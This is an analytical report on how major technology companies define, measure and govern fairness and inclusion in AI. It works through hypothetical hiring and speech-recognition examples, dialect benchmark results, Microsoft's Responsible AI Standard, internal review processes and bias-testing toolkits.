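Because its error rates are equal, the hiring model can satisfy both Facebook's "work equally well" and Microsoft's test for "similarly situated" groups, as long as "similar" means similarly qualified. Google's promise to "avoid unfair bias" doesn't settle whether the model is acceptable, because people can use the phrase correctly and still disagree. One person can call the 21-point gap in selection rates fair because it follows qualifications, while another can call it unfair because B's members went to worse schools.

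An employer would struggle to confirm that the error rates are equal. To calculate how often the model wrongly rejects qualified people, the employer has to know which rejected applicants were qualified, but it never sees them work. It does know its selection rates, and after some months it can measure precision, the share of the people it hired who were up to the job. The groups differ on both of these measures.

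Microsoft's test also depends on what counts as a qualification. Suppose an employer counts an unbroken work history as one. A model that rejects most people returning from parental leave would then treat similarly situated applicants alike, even if most of those it rejects are women. As of July 2025, Microsoft still used the phrase "similarly situated" in training material on the six principles it shares with its subsidiary GitHub.

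### Who decided who was qualified?

Fazelpour and Danks warned that the label "qualified" may reflect old discrimination. Suppose that B has 50 qualified applicants, like A, but the employer's records, shaped by prejudiced managers, list only 20 of them as qualified. The model accepts 10% of the other 30, the same rate as for anyone else labeled "unqualified".

| | Group A | Group B, by the records | Group B, in fact |
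|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Qualified and accepted | 40 | 16 | 19 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 62% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The model turns away 62% of B's qualified applicants and 20% of A's, but the employer sees only the first two columns of figures, where the error rates match. A test that relies on the same records can't reveal this gap, because the records are wrong.

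An employer can measure the selection gap without knowing who was qualified, because it only has to count whom it selected. This is a good argument for watching selection rates in hiring, as Microsoft's 2022 Standard did. But the same 21-point gap would appear if the labels were accurate and B had fewer qualified applicants, so the employer can't infer the cause from the gap alone. It needs evidence from outside its records, such as work samples marked by people who don't know each applicant's group.

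The companies can reasonably reply that a principle has to cover many products. In 2021 Facebook used AI to rank posts, look for hate speech and keep people in a camera's frame. A rule about selection rates makes sense for job applicants but not for a camera.

The reply is a good reason for a principle not to name a measure, but a weaker reason for not mentioning labels, because any product that learns from past human judgments can inherit their mistakes. A company could promise that its teams will record where their labels came from and for whom they might be wrong. This promise would be general enough to cover hiring, lending and medicine.

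### Four meanings of inclusion

Companies use "inclusion" and "inclusiveness" in at least four senses. The first is accessibility, which means that disabled people can use the product, as when a deaf applicant can complete an interview in the video hiring product. The second is coverage of languages and cultures, which means that the product also works for an applicant who speaks Swahili or a regional dialect. The third is representation in data, which requires that the recordings used for training and testing include enough people like the applicants. The fourth is diversity among the people who build the product and the outsiders they consult.

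The table sorts the companies' wordings by these meanings. It covers texts on fairness that also mention inclusion, Microsoft's *Apply the inclusiveness principle* (training material about AI in education), a customer support page summarising Microsoft's principles, and a progress update by Meta (2023).

| Text | Wording | Meaning of inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, principles page, September 2026 | "empower everyone and engage all people, regardless of their backgrounds" | Unspecified, followed by a question about "people of all abilities" |
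| Microsoft, training unit, June 2024 | "a broad range of human needs and experiences" | Accessibility |
| Microsoft, Standard, 2022 | "inclusive in accordance with the Microsoft Accessibility Standards" | Accessibility |
| Microsoft, education training, May 2024 | "work well for diverse learner groups and not disadvantage anyone" | Accessibility, dialects, and equal performance across skin tones, ages and genders |
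| Microsoft, support page, October 2025 | "empower and engage global communities" | Consulting under-served communities |
| Facebook, five pillars, June 2021 | "inclusive of a broad range of voices in our decision-making" | Diversity of staff and outsiders |
| Meta, progress update, January 2023 | "more inclusive AI products" | Representation in data |
| Google, current principles, adopted February 2025 | "universally accessible and useful" | No inclusion principle; these words from its mission come closest |

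Microsoft's idea of inclusiveness was much narrower in its rules for engineers than in its public principle, which covers all people, whatever their backgrounds. The 2022 Standard had a single inclusiveness goal, under which teams had to follow the company's Accessibility Standards, and it had no numbered requirements of its own. Teams also had to assess the "inclusiveness" of their data sets and collect more data to close gaps, but Microsoft put that requirement under fairness. An engineer deciding whether a speech recogniser should handle Swahili would have found no answer under inclusiveness, and the fairness goals would have helped only if the team had already identified Swahili speakers as a group at risk.

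The narrow version has the advantage that a team can tell when it has failed to meet it, because accessibility has laws and published standards. In the training unit, Microsoft tells readers to follow them and to have people with disabilities test their systems. Microsoft also describes moving accessibility checks to an earlier stage of software development. It gives no comparable instructions in any of its texts for engaging people "regardless of their backgrounds".

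Under the joint heading "Fairness & Inclusion", Facebook explained fairness mainly through its products and inclusion through people. It described a Diversity Advisory Council and an Inclusive Product Council, through which employees advised product teams on how new products might affect particular communities. It also said it was setting "clear D&I expectations" (diversity and inclusion) for its AI managers. By 2023 Meta was calling products inclusive when the data behind them was diverse. It also extended its promise of equal performance to people regardless of "what language they are using", which is a very demanding standard because people speak thousands of languages.

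Google uses "accessible" to mean available. Its 2026 progress report sets the goal of making AI's benefits "accessible to everyone", without singling out disabled people. The report also describes expanding products around the world in phases, to leave time for safety work in different languages and regions. This caution is sensible, but speakers of some languages wait longer as a result, and a company that cares about inclusion would want to track how long.

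### Equal errors can still exclude people

Suppose a captioning tool gets 40% of words wrong in one language, for men and women alike. A company would find no gap in a bias test that compares the sexes. But a deaf viewer can hardly follow the news with that many errors, so the tool still excludes speakers of that language.

The meanings of inclusion can also conflict. Microsoft lists real-time transcription among the AI tools that already help people with hearing impairments. If a tool captions English well but another language poorly, it improves accessibility for deaf English speakers and does almost nothing for deaf speakers of the other language.

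Fairness measures compare groups, whereas inclusion also requires a level of performance that makes a product worth using. In its 2022 Standard, Microsoft allowed for both by telling teams to document a maximum gap in quality of service between groups and "any target minimum performance level for all groups". The word "any" appears to have made the minimum optional. A team that compared only men and women, with a maximum gap of 5 points and no minimum, would have passed the captioning tool, even though the tool would have failed a requirement that 90% of words be correct.

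An improvement can widen the gap between groups. Suppose a captioning tool has the same error rate for men and women, and engineers reduce it to 10% for men and 15% for women. Everyone now gets much better captions, but there is a new gap of 5 percentage points. That gap deserves attention, but a team that judged the tool by the gap alone would conclude that it had become worse.

One could object that the original tool was simply unfair to speakers of one language. If it gets 5% of words wrong in English, the gap between the languages is 35 points, and a team that compared them would find it. This is a good reason for bias tests to cover language. However, a comparison needs data from both languages, and a company that never offers captions in a language records no errors for that language's speakers. Under the 2022 Standard, teams chose which groups to examine partly by the "geographic areas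 where the system will be deployed", so they would probably not have considered people elsewhere.

The hiring case has the same weakness. A deaf applicant who can't get through a video interview may never be counted among the 200 applicants in the table, and so would not affect the selection rates, error rates or precision.

### Data for finding the gaps

Companies can measure differences only between groups that appear in their test data. In 2021 Facebook released Casual Conversations, a set of over 45,000 videos for checking how accurate researchers' vision and audio models were for people of different ages, genders and apparent skin tones, and in different lighting. In its 2023 update Meta announced a second version, with a new set of categories and data collection in several countries. It had also released two data sets for testing language models, with terms for gender identity, age,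 race and disability.

Even a large collection leaves few examples in each group once a tester divides it by combinations of traits. With 20 videos of older women with dark skin, a tester would expect one failure from a camera that fails 5% of the time and three from one that fails 15% of the time, but either camera could easily produce either result by chance. Representation in data therefore matters even to a company that cares only about fairness, because it can't detect a gap in failure rates without enough examples.

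The categories matter as well as the number of examples. In May 2022 Google adopted the Monk Skin Tone Scale, which the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk developed. It has ten tones, whereas the more widely used Fitzpatrick scale has six (Axios, *Google adopts more inclusive skin tone model*, 2022). A scale with fewer tones can hide differences in error rates. If a face detector misses 2% of faces in one shade and 10% in a darker one, a tester who groups equal numbers of photos of each into one category sees only a 6% miss rate.

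Google released the scale openly and said it used the scale to evaluate and improve models that detect faces. It also planned to show a wider range of skin tones in image searches and test new photo filters with the scale. In Google's research, people in the United States found the scale more representative of their own skin than the industry standard, especially if their skin was dark. Google gave no error rates by skin tone in the announcement, so readers could not see what it had found by using the scale.

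### Languages and dialects

Microsoft's clearest recent work on language coverage is PazaBench, a public speech recognition leaderboard that it launched in 2026. According to Microsoft Research's *Paza*, it covered 39 African languages at launch, and by August 2026 Microsoft Research's *PazaBench Leaderboard* listed 61 languages and 53 models. The leaderboard shows results for each language separately, so a model with a 40% error rate in one language would score badly there even if it made as many mistakes for men as for women.

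The leaderboard gives error rates for words and for characters. Both are useful because some languages build long words out of many parts, and a single wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error. If every word in a transcript has ten letters, and 40% of the words have one wrong letter each, the word error rate is 40% but the character error rate is only 4%. A reader could probably follow that transcript, although a wrong letter can sometimes change the meaning. Whether a 40% word error rate excludes people therefore depends somewhat on the language.

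Microsoft Research also trained its own speech models for six Kenyan languages and had farmers try early versions of the Kikuyu and Swahili models on mobile phones. The farmers identified where transcripts failed and which mistakes were most disruptive. An error rate can't provide this information because it counts a wrong filler word and a wrong fertiliser dose equally. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) presents the leaderboard as part of the company's response to a widening divide in who benefits from AI. Microsoft thus treats language coverage as an important problem, even though its 2022 inclusiveness goal dealt only with accessibility.

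Google has worked to address the shortage of data behind these problems. Slator's *Academia and Big Tech Building the Core Infrastructure for African Language AI* describes WAXAL, an openly licensed collection of African speech data that Google developed with African institutions. Developers can use it for speech recognition and speech generation.

Supporting a language doesn't guarantee good service for everyone who speaks it. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) introduces a set of tests for African-accented English, and argues from earlier work on African languages that "without targeted test suites, systematic deficiencies remain undetected". A system could have an excellent overall score for English and still perform poorly on some accents.

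For text, Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that AI works best in English and that the gap is wider than global benchmarks suggest. One piece of evidence is HELM Arabic, a set of seven tests on which a model from the regional developer Arabic.ai scored 0.86, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.82 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 0.81. These scores are weak evidence of a gap between languages, because they compare different models in Arabic rather than the same model in Arabic and English. Regional models also don't always score highest, as GPT-5.2 came first on a leaderboard for more than 20 Indian languages.

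The Index's evidence on dialect is much stronger, because it compares the same models on the same kind of commonsense reasoning question in standard Slovenian and in the dialect of Cerkno, a town in western Slovenia.

| Model | Standard Slovenian | Cerkno dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 88.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 90.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.0% | 53.6% |

Each question offers two answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The two weaker models did little better than that in the dialect, although a user who tested them only in standard Slovenian would have thought them quite capable. GPT-5's accuracy fell far less, but its error rate still rose from 0.2% in standard Slovenian to 11.4% in the dialect. Newer models have since replaced all three. The gap has probably narrowed if better models continue to lose less accuracy in dialect, but companies would need to test dialects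 separately to know.

Meta's Llama 3.3 lost 33 points on this test, less than two years after Meta wrote that products should work equally well whatever language people use. This drop breaks the promise only if dialects count as languages, and a speaker from Cerkno might reasonably think they should.

### Who builds the systems

Both Meta and Google dropped commitments on staff diversity in early 2025. Meta announced its changes to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) in a January memo, which Axios (2025) printed in *Read: Meta's memo to employees rolling back DEI programs*. The company disbanded its DEI team and ended its equity and inclusion training, its programme for buying from diverse-owned businesses, and its "Diverse Slate Approach", a hiring practice meant to ensure that managers considered candidates from under-represented groups. It had already ended its representation goals for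 women and ethnic minorities. Meta said it made the changes because the legal and policy landscape was changing and because some people understood "DEI" to mean preferential treatment.

The memo eliminated the DEI team, which Facebook had described in 2021, under its inclusion pillar, as one of two teams that gathered views from outside experts and under-represented communities. Meta still lists "Fairness & Inclusion" among its principles. Maxine Williams, formerly chief diversity officer, moved to a role focused on "accessibility and engagement", so Meta kept a senior post for accessibility but gave up the one for staff diversity.

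In the memo, Meta also took a position on fairness in hiring. It promised consistent practices and no preferential treatment based on characteristics such as race or gender, which is close to treating people in similar situations alike. In advertising, Meta had regarded it as a fairness problem if a job advert reached fewer women than men, even when the advertiser had treated both alike. Meta can defend holding both positions, since choosing an employee differs from distributing information about a job, but they show that "fairness" can mean different things even within one company.

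On 5 February 2025, the day after it announced its new AI principles, Google told its staff that it was dropping its diversity-based hiring targets. In an email quoted by Reuters' *Google scraps diversity-based hiring targets* (2025), Fiona Cicconi, the chief people officer of Google's parent company Alphabet, wrote that "in the future we will no longer have aspirational goals" for hiring. Liedtke's *Google scraps diversity hiring goals* (2025) reported that Alphabet also cut a sentence from its annual report about building a workforce "representative of the users we serve". Google said that it was reviewing its programmes and that, as a federal contractor, it was evaluating changes required by recent court decisions and executive orders. The timing alone is poor evidence that Google shortened the passage on bias in its AI principles for the same reason.

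Google had made real progress on at least one of the abandoned goals. In 2020 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had aimed to raise the representation of under-represented groups in leadership by 30% by 2025. Liedtke gives the shares for 2020 and 2024:

| Share of Google's leadership | 2020 | 2024 | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.6% | 5.1% | 96% |
| Hispanic | 3.7% | 4.3% | 16% |
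| Women | 26.7% | 32.8% | 23% |

If the goal was for Black and Hispanic leaders combined, Google had already passed it, because their share rose from 6.3% to 9.4%, or by about half. Progress across the whole workforce was slower. Women made up 33.8% of Google's US employees in its 2024 report, compared with 29.0% ten years earlier (HR Brew, 2025).

These changes don't necessarily make the companies' AI less inclusive, because a company can get some of the knowledge its staff lack from outsiders. Google got its skin tone scale from a sociologist outside the company, and Microsoft learned from Kenyan farmers which transcription errors mattered most. But someone inside the company has to notice that a product may fail a group before anyone thinks to ask that group, which is presumably why Microsoft lists a diverse design team among its steps towards fairness. Meta argued in its memo that "cognitively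 diverse teams", whose members differ in background, skills, political views and experience, would build products that serve everyone.

It has also become harder to find out who builds these systems. In November 2025 HR Brew reported that Google and Microsoft had skipped their diversity reports, and UnHerd (2025), in an opinion piece, added Meta to the list. The US government may not provide the missing figures. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law on job discrimination, opposes the annual demographic reports that employers send it. She argues that such reports risk pushing companies to justify discriminatory practices in the name of diversity (Savage and Olson, 2026). Without published figures, outsiders can't tell whether Meta's AI teams are becoming as diverse as the people who use its products, which was Facebook's stated aim in 2021.

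## What do companies require of their own engineers?

Microsoft's fairness rules for engineers grew partly out of a failure in its own products. When it published its Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft (2022) cited a March 2020 academic study that tested speech-to-text products from across the industry and found error rates for some Black and African American communities nearly double those for white users. Microsoft concluded that its pre-release tests had not covered enough of the ways people speak. It brought in a sociolinguist, began collecting more varied recordings, and later turned the steps it had followed into rules for its other teams.

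The rules have three fairness goals, F1 to F3, one for each kind of harm. The table sets out what Microsoft required under each.

| | F1: quality of service | F2: allocation | F3: stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that may serve some groups worse, if Microsoft can remedy this by building them differently | Those that directly affect access to finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare | Those that describe or depict people, cultures or society |
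| Name groups at risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check data sets for those groups | Yes | Yes | No such step |
| Limits the team must set | Largest gap in performance, plus any minimum level | Largest gap in the rates at which groups receive something | None |
| Test, then reconsider the design | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Record "justifiable factors" | Yes | Yes | No such step |
| Tell customers about | Groups that may miss the minimum, and gaps that may exceed the limit | Any remaining gap | The risks |

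F1 covers "people impacted by the system" as well as its users, so it protects job applicants who never see the software that ranks them. Microsoft's public principle left unclear whether such people were covered. F2 has a narrower scope, and its list of domains omits criminal justice, so it would not cover a program like COMPAS, which scores defendants. Microsoft's separate review of Sensitive Uses would probably apply to such a program, because one of the criteria is a serious effect on someone's legal status.

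### A speech recogniser, step by step

Suppose a Microsoft team is building a speech recogniser to sell to other companies. Under F1, the team first names the groups that may get worse service, including groups defined by a combination of traits. Here it names the speakers of three accents, X, Y and Z. The team records these groups in an Impact Assessment, using a template that Microsoft (2022) released with the Standard. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts.

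The team then checks how many recordings of each accent it has and collects more where there are too few. It chooses a data set for the test and a measure, here the share of words the recogniser gets wrong. It also decides which components to test separately. A recogniser may have one component that detects speech and another that transcribes it, and either could fail more often for one accent.

Next the team decides that the recogniser may get at most 15% of words wrong for any accent, and that error rates may differ by at most 5 percentage points between accents. In the test, the error rates are 8% for X, 12% for Y and 17% for Z.

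Accent Z fails both tests because its 17% error rate is above the 15% limit and 9 points above X's rate. Y passes both. An overall average would have hidden Z's failure. If 80% of users speak with accent X, 15% with Y and 5% with Z, the recogniser gets about 9% of all words wrong, which is well below the 15% limit.

The team has to reconsider the design, including the training data and the objective function, which is the quantity the model is trained to improve. It could, for example, make errors on accent Z count for more during training. Reducing Z's error rate to 15% would not be enough, because it would still be 7 points above X's. It has to reach 13%, or lower if the redesign also reduces X's error rate. Microsoft also told teams to minimise gaps that were already within the limit, such as the 4 points between X and Y. It acknowledged that "it is seldom clear how to make such tradeoffs"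 and told teams to consult a lawyer about their approach.

If a gap remains, the team records any "justifiable factors" that account for it. Microsoft's example for speech recognition is background noise. Suppose that 60% of the test recordings for Z come from noisy places, compared with 20% for X, and that the recogniser makes these errors:

| | Quiet recordings | Noisy recordings | Share that are noisy | Overall error rate |
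|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent X | 6% | 16% | 20% | 8% |
| Accent Z | 11% | 21% | 60% | 17% |

If Z had the same share of noisy recordings as X, its error rate would be $0.8 \times 11 + 0.2 \times 21 = 13\%$. Noise therefore accounts for 4 of the 9 points, and the other 5 probably come from the accent itself. The team could honestly record noise as a justifiable factor for those 4 points. But if speakers of Z often work in markets or on building sites, the system will still get 17% of their words wrong in daily use. Microsoft used "justifiable" to mean both that a factor explains a gap and that it makes the gap acceptable, but a factor can do the first without the second.

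Finally, the team decides how often to repeat the test and tells customers which problems remain. Because other companies build on the recogniser, this information goes into its Transparency Note.

### Teams set their own limits

The team chose the limits of 15% errors and a 5-point gap, as Microsoft's Standard gives no figure for either. The same recogniser would have passed if the team had allowed 20% errors and a 10-point gap.

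A looser limit also reduces what the team must disclose. F1 requires the team to tell customers about gaps that may exceed its limit, so it doesn't require a team with a 10-point limit to mention the 9-point gap. F2 is better designed in this respect, because it requires the team to publish any remaining gap in allocation, whatever limit it chose.

Whether a system passes can also depend on the measure a team chooses. Microsoft let teams set the largest allowed gap in absolute or relative terms. With a relative limit of 20%, the recogniser fails if the team counts wrong words, because its 17% error rate for Z is more than twice its 8% rate for X. It passes if the team counts correct words, because 83% for Z is only about a tenth less than 92% for X.

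Letting teams set their own acceptable error rates makes sense, because a 15% error rate might be tolerable for searching old recordings but dangerous for dictating prescriptions. That doesn't explain why teams need not justify the rates they choose. Microsoft recommended, but did not require, that teams talk to members of the groups at risk, perhaps through a "Community Jury", so a team could set the acceptable error rate for a group without consulting any of its members.

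Reviewers could object to a lax limit if they see it. In F1, Microsoft specifically told teams to put the list of groups in the Impact Assessment, but gave no such instruction for the limits. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, a page for customers, describes the assessment more broadly, saying that teams use it to document their outcomes for each requirement. If teams follow that description, reviewers see the limits too.

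### What happens when a team misses its limit?

Under F1 to F3, a team that misses its own fairness limit must reconsider the design, explain any remaining shortfall and tell customers. It may then release the product, since none of the steps requires it to delay or cancel the release.

Elsewhere in the Standard, Microsoft attached firmer consequences to failure. If a system misses its release criteria for human oversight, the team must consult the reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap until it can be closed. If evidence shows that a system is not fit for one of its intended uses, the team must either stop advertising that use and warn current customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system. A similar rule applies to fairness targets only after release. When a system no longer meets a target, the team must agree with reviewers on a plan to close the gap. The words "no longer"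 make it unclear whether the rule covers a system that never met the target.

Microsoft used the fitness rule in 2022 to retire tools that inferred people's emotions, gender and age from their faces. For emotion inference, it cited the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are, privacy concerns, and doubts about whether such inferences hold across regions and demographic groups. The last reason is close to a fairness concern, so Microsoft can withdraw a feature that works badly for some groups even though F1 has no stopping rule.

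Microsoft could have required a reviewer to approve any release that misses a fairness limit. It already required teams to consult reviewers about missed criteria for human oversight. Requiring approval would have avoided most of the problems with an automatic ban on release. Speakers of Z might prefer a recogniser with a 17% error rate to none at all, and a ban would also take the product away from speakers of X and Y. Teams would also have a strong incentive to set lenient limits if missing one meant cancelling a launch.

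### The hiring model under F2

If the team had set a limit of 10 points, the hiring model's 21-point gap in selection rates would exceed it, and F2 would require the team to look for a redesign that narrows the gap.

The obvious justifiable factor to record is the difference in qualifications between groups A and B, which would probably excuse the gap under Microsoft's "similarly situated" wording. Microsoft gave background noise and image resolution as examples of justifiable factors for F1, but it gave none for F2, where it is much harder to argue that a factor justifies a gap.

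The choice of redesign depends on whether the employer's records of who is qualified are accurate. If they are, the team can narrow the gap by lowering the selection threshold for B, for example to select 36 people and meet the four-fifths rule. If the records are wrong and B has 50 qualified applicants, as A does, the team can correct the records and retrain the model. The third row assumes that the retrained model again accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of the others.

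| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Qualified people among those selected from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, accurate records | 45 | 24 | 16 |
| Lower bar for B, accurate records | 45 | 36 | 20 at most |
| Corrected records, retrained model | 45 | 45 | 40 |

With the lower bar, 16 of the 36 people selected from B are unqualified even in the best case, and the model wrongly accepts 20% of B's unqualified applicants but only 10% of A's. F1 also applies to the hiring model because the model affects applicants. If a team had chosen error rates as its F1 measure, narrowing the gap under F2 would therefore create one under F1. Microsoft gave no rule for which goal should take priority.

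Correcting the records removes the gap without that drawback, so a team should check the records before it changes the bar. The fairness goals don't include this check, but the goal on fitness for purpose comes close to requiring it. Under that goal, Microsoft told teams to document how well a model's output "represents the concept it is intended to represent", and to analyse the limitations. For the hiring model, a team would have to ask whether high ratings from a past manager for similar people are a good stand-in for being qualified. None of the companies promises to ask this in its public principles. The 2022 rule would have been stronger if it had also required teams to ask for which groups the stand-in is worst.

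F2 leaves two gaps in the protection of applicants. First, the team reports the remaining difference to its customer, the employer, but need not tell the applicants. Second, the Standard applies only to Microsoft's own systems. According to Microsoft, an employer that builds a hiring model on Microsoft's cloud platform is responsible for the model's design, so F2 would not bind that employer.

### Stereotypes without a number

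F3 would cover the hiring product's written summaries of applicants. The team names the groups at risk, plans and carries out an evaluation, reconsiders the design and publishes information about the risks. It does not have to choose a measure or set a limit.

Suppose the team has the product summarise 1,000 applications twice each, once with a woman's name and once with a man's. The word "supportive" describes the applicant in 300 of the summaries with women's names and 120 of those with men's. Because the applications are otherwise identical, the 18-point difference is strong evidence that the product stereotypes. F3 requires the team to try to minimise the potential for stereotyping but lets the team decide when it has done enough, so the result is neither a pass nor a fail.

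Microsoft conceded that methods for reducing these harms lag, which is a fair reason not to demand a particular result. It is a weaker reason not to require a measure, since a team can count words in paired summaries even if it doesn't know how to fix the model. The best argument for Microsoft's choice not to require one is that a count can miss the harm. A summary might avoid the word "supportive" and still be condescending, and a team with a numerical target might remove the word and stop there. Microsoft instead recommended red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs, which can find problems that nobody thought to count.

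### The re-engineered Standard

Microsoft added separate requirements for generative AI in 2023 and further guidance in 2024 and 2025, then rebuilt the whole Standard. It described the new version in its 2026 transparency report, which Lagonsin (2026) covered in *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report*. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped write the new Standard, and the company checked its structure against more than 100 laws and proposed laws.

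The new Standard divides requirements by Microsoft's role and by when they apply. A Developer Chapter covers the AI that Microsoft builds, and a Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft deploys for its employees or the public. Core requirements always apply, while scenario requirements apply only in certain cases. Microsoft's examples of scenarios are frontier models (the most capable ones), AI agents and "sensitive interactions", such as emotional conversations with a chatbot. Core requirements also differ between models, the platforms that customers build on, and finished applications.

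Microsoft wants to be able to change one part of its Responsible AI Standard without rewriting the rest. If a new kind of agent creates a new risk, the company can add a scenario requirement for agents and leave the rules for speech recognisers unchanged. Microsoft has also moved formerly separate policies into the Standard, which should make them harder for teams to overlook.

The Deployer Chapter fills a gap in the 2022 Standard, whose goals were about "Microsoft AI systems". If Microsoft's recruiters used another company's software to screen applicants, the 2022 Standard would not clearly have covered it. Under the new chapter, the team deploying such a tool must study the developer's documentation, check whether the use is sensitive or prohibited, assess the risks and train the people who supervise it. It must also document any remaining risk and its reasons for going ahead, which is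 much like recording justifiable factors. Microsoft's description of the chapter covers accuracy, reliability and human oversight, but not the comparison of results between demographic groups.

Microsoft has publicly described the new Standard, but its 2026 report doesn't print the requirements. The report doesn't mention F1, F2 or F3, so outsiders can't tell from it whether teams must still set a largest permitted gap. In March 2026, before Microsoft announced the new version, its customer page still referred readers to the 2022 text as the full Standard.

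The goals probably survive in some form. Fairness is still one of Microsoft's six principles, and the company says the Standard puts those principles into practice. Microsoft has also added tests of "fair representation of people", the subject of F3, to its internal testing platform. An allocation goal would fit among the scenario requirements, since it only applied to certain domains.

The published examples are less encouraging. One of the report's main case studies covers MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, which generate pictures from written descriptions. F3 applies to systems that depict people, so it clearly covers image generators. An obvious test would be to request 100 pictures of engineers and 100 of nurses and count the women in each set. But Microsoft writes that the developers identified violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks, and the case study describes testing in some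 detail without mentioning stereotypes. Reviewers checked more than 2,000 pictures from the second model for harmful content. Microsoft may have tested for stereotypes and left out the results, since the case study covers only the risks "in focus". Even so, stereotyping is a well-known problem in pictures of people, so the omission is better evidence of Microsoft's priorities than a missing fairness test for an AI assistant's memory would be.

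Another case study shows that a company can avoid some harms by having its product refuse certain tasks. Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office work such as sending emails, refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics, so a manager can't use it to rank staff unfairly. This rule is sensible for a general office assistant, but a hiring product can't adopt it because its purpose is to rank people.

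### Who reviews the engineers' work?

At Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI writes the company's policies and reviews Sensitive Uses. The Responsible AI Council sits above it. President Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott lead the council, which includes vice presidents from all parts of the business. A committee of the board of directors oversees the programme. Below the council, "champions" in the product groups help teams apply the Standard.

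These reviewers know the products and can see unreleased systems, which outsiders usually can't. But they all work for the company that wants to sell the products, or sit on its board. The Office of Responsible AI has an especially wide role. Microsoft says it writes the internal rules, judges the hardest cases and helps shape public policy on AI. Its judgments may still be sound, but before relying on them, an outsider would need to know how often it refuses a product or demands changes.

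Microsoft does not publish this figure in its 2026 report. It counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI for the latest year, or about ten per working day. Some of these reviews may be brief. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software then directs them to the requirements for their product's level of risk. This reasonably reserves effort for risky products, but it means that reviews can involve very different amounts of scrutiny.

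Microsoft's Sensitive Uses reviews are more demanding. A system qualifies for review if its use or misuse could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A hiring model qualifies because it could affect someone's life opportunities. Microsoft reports over 1,900 submissions since 2019, about a quarter of them in the latest year.

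Microsoft breaks down the latest 450 or so cases by technology and, in part, by industry. More than 30% involved AI agents or similar systems. Nearly 30% were custom products for particular customers. Of those custom products, about 21% (roughly 28) were in healthcare and life sciences and 10% (roughly 13) were in financial services. Microsoft gives no figure for hiring or for how many of the 450 cases included a comparison between demographic groups.

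The totals don't show whether reviewers approved every product unchanged or sent half of them back. A larger total may reflect closer scrutiny or just more products. The counts would be much more informative if Microsoft also published how many products reviewers rejected, how many they changed, how many had a fairness limit, and how many failed to meet it. Microsoft could do this without revealing anything about a particular product.

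Microsoft does stop some deployments automatically. Its website has an AI agent that answers customers' questions about products and prices. The teams responsible for the agent run automated tests of whether it is safe and whether its answers match their sources, and they "halt deployment if quality bars are not met". A team could apply the same kind of rule to a fairness limit. Choosing the limit would again be difficult, but Microsoft has evidently managed to set one for the accuracy of the agent's answers.

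### Google and Meta

Google and Meta have described their internal fairness work mostly in terms of tools, training data and advisers, and have said less about what a product team must do before release. A speech recogniser could do well on the safety, privacy and security benchmarks in Google's 2025 progress report and still get twice as many words wrong for one accent as for another. Readers of that report would not learn whether anyone at Google has to check for such a gap.

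Employees who advise product teams, as they did through Facebook's councils, can point out a group that the team never thought to name, which F1 can't do. But a team can take advice and still release a camera that fails more often on darker skin. F1 would at least require the team to measure the difference. The two approaches work best together, with advisers suggesting the groups and a rule requiring the team to test the product on them.

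Meta's reported break-up of its Responsible AI team in 2023 shows a weakness of relying on a central group of specialists. If they do the fairness work themselves, much of it may stop when the company reassigns them, unless other teams take it over. Microsoft made its product teams responsible for measuring gaps, so that duty could outlast a reorganisation at headquarters. The reviews are more vulnerable to a reorganisation, because they need someone outside the product team with the time and authority to question a 10-point limit.

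## How do companies look for bias in their systems?

Companies use much the same method to test for bias in systems that classify or rank people, such as the hiring model. A team collects examples for which it knows the right answer, splits them by demographic group, and computes the system's results for each group. It then checks whether chance could explain any difference and looks for a cause.

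Meta checks its models for bias with Fairness Flow, an internal tool that it launched in 2018 and later described publicly (Facebook, 2021). An engineer supplies the model's predictions, the correct labels, each person's group, and a weight for each example so that the sample represents the whole population. The tool reports how many examples each group has, how accurate the model is for each group, and whether it systematically over- or underestimates the outcome for any group. It only diagnoses problems. In 2021 product teams could choose whether to use it, but Facebook hoped to make thorough assessments compulsory later.

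Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a service for customers who build models on its cloud, can look for bias earlier, before a model is trained. Hardt, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Clarify*, describe measures that need only the data. One of them compares the share of positive labels in each group. In the hiring case, it would show a 30-point difference in recorded qualifications when it is easiest to ask whether the records are right.

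*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) presents IBM's open-source toolkit, which launched with more than 71 bias measures because no single measure suits every context. Amazon's engineers considered offering fewer to avoid overwhelming users, but chose a wide range for the same reason. A team with 71 measures can probably find one that makes its model look fair, so it should choose which to use before it sees the results.

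### Could the gap be chance?

The hiring model's selection rates differ by 21 percentage points between two groups of 100 applicants. The gap would differ somewhat in another sample from the same population, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 34 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The finding that error rates are equal is much less certain. Only 20 of B's applicants are qualified, and the model rejected 4 of them. The confidence interval for that rejection rate is about 8% to 42%, so the model could still be rejecting qualified applicants from B twice as often as those from A.

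Toolkits can estimate such intervals by bootstrapping. The software draws 200 applicants at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recomputes the gap. It repeats this many times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit gained this feature in *v0.10.0*, released in 2023.

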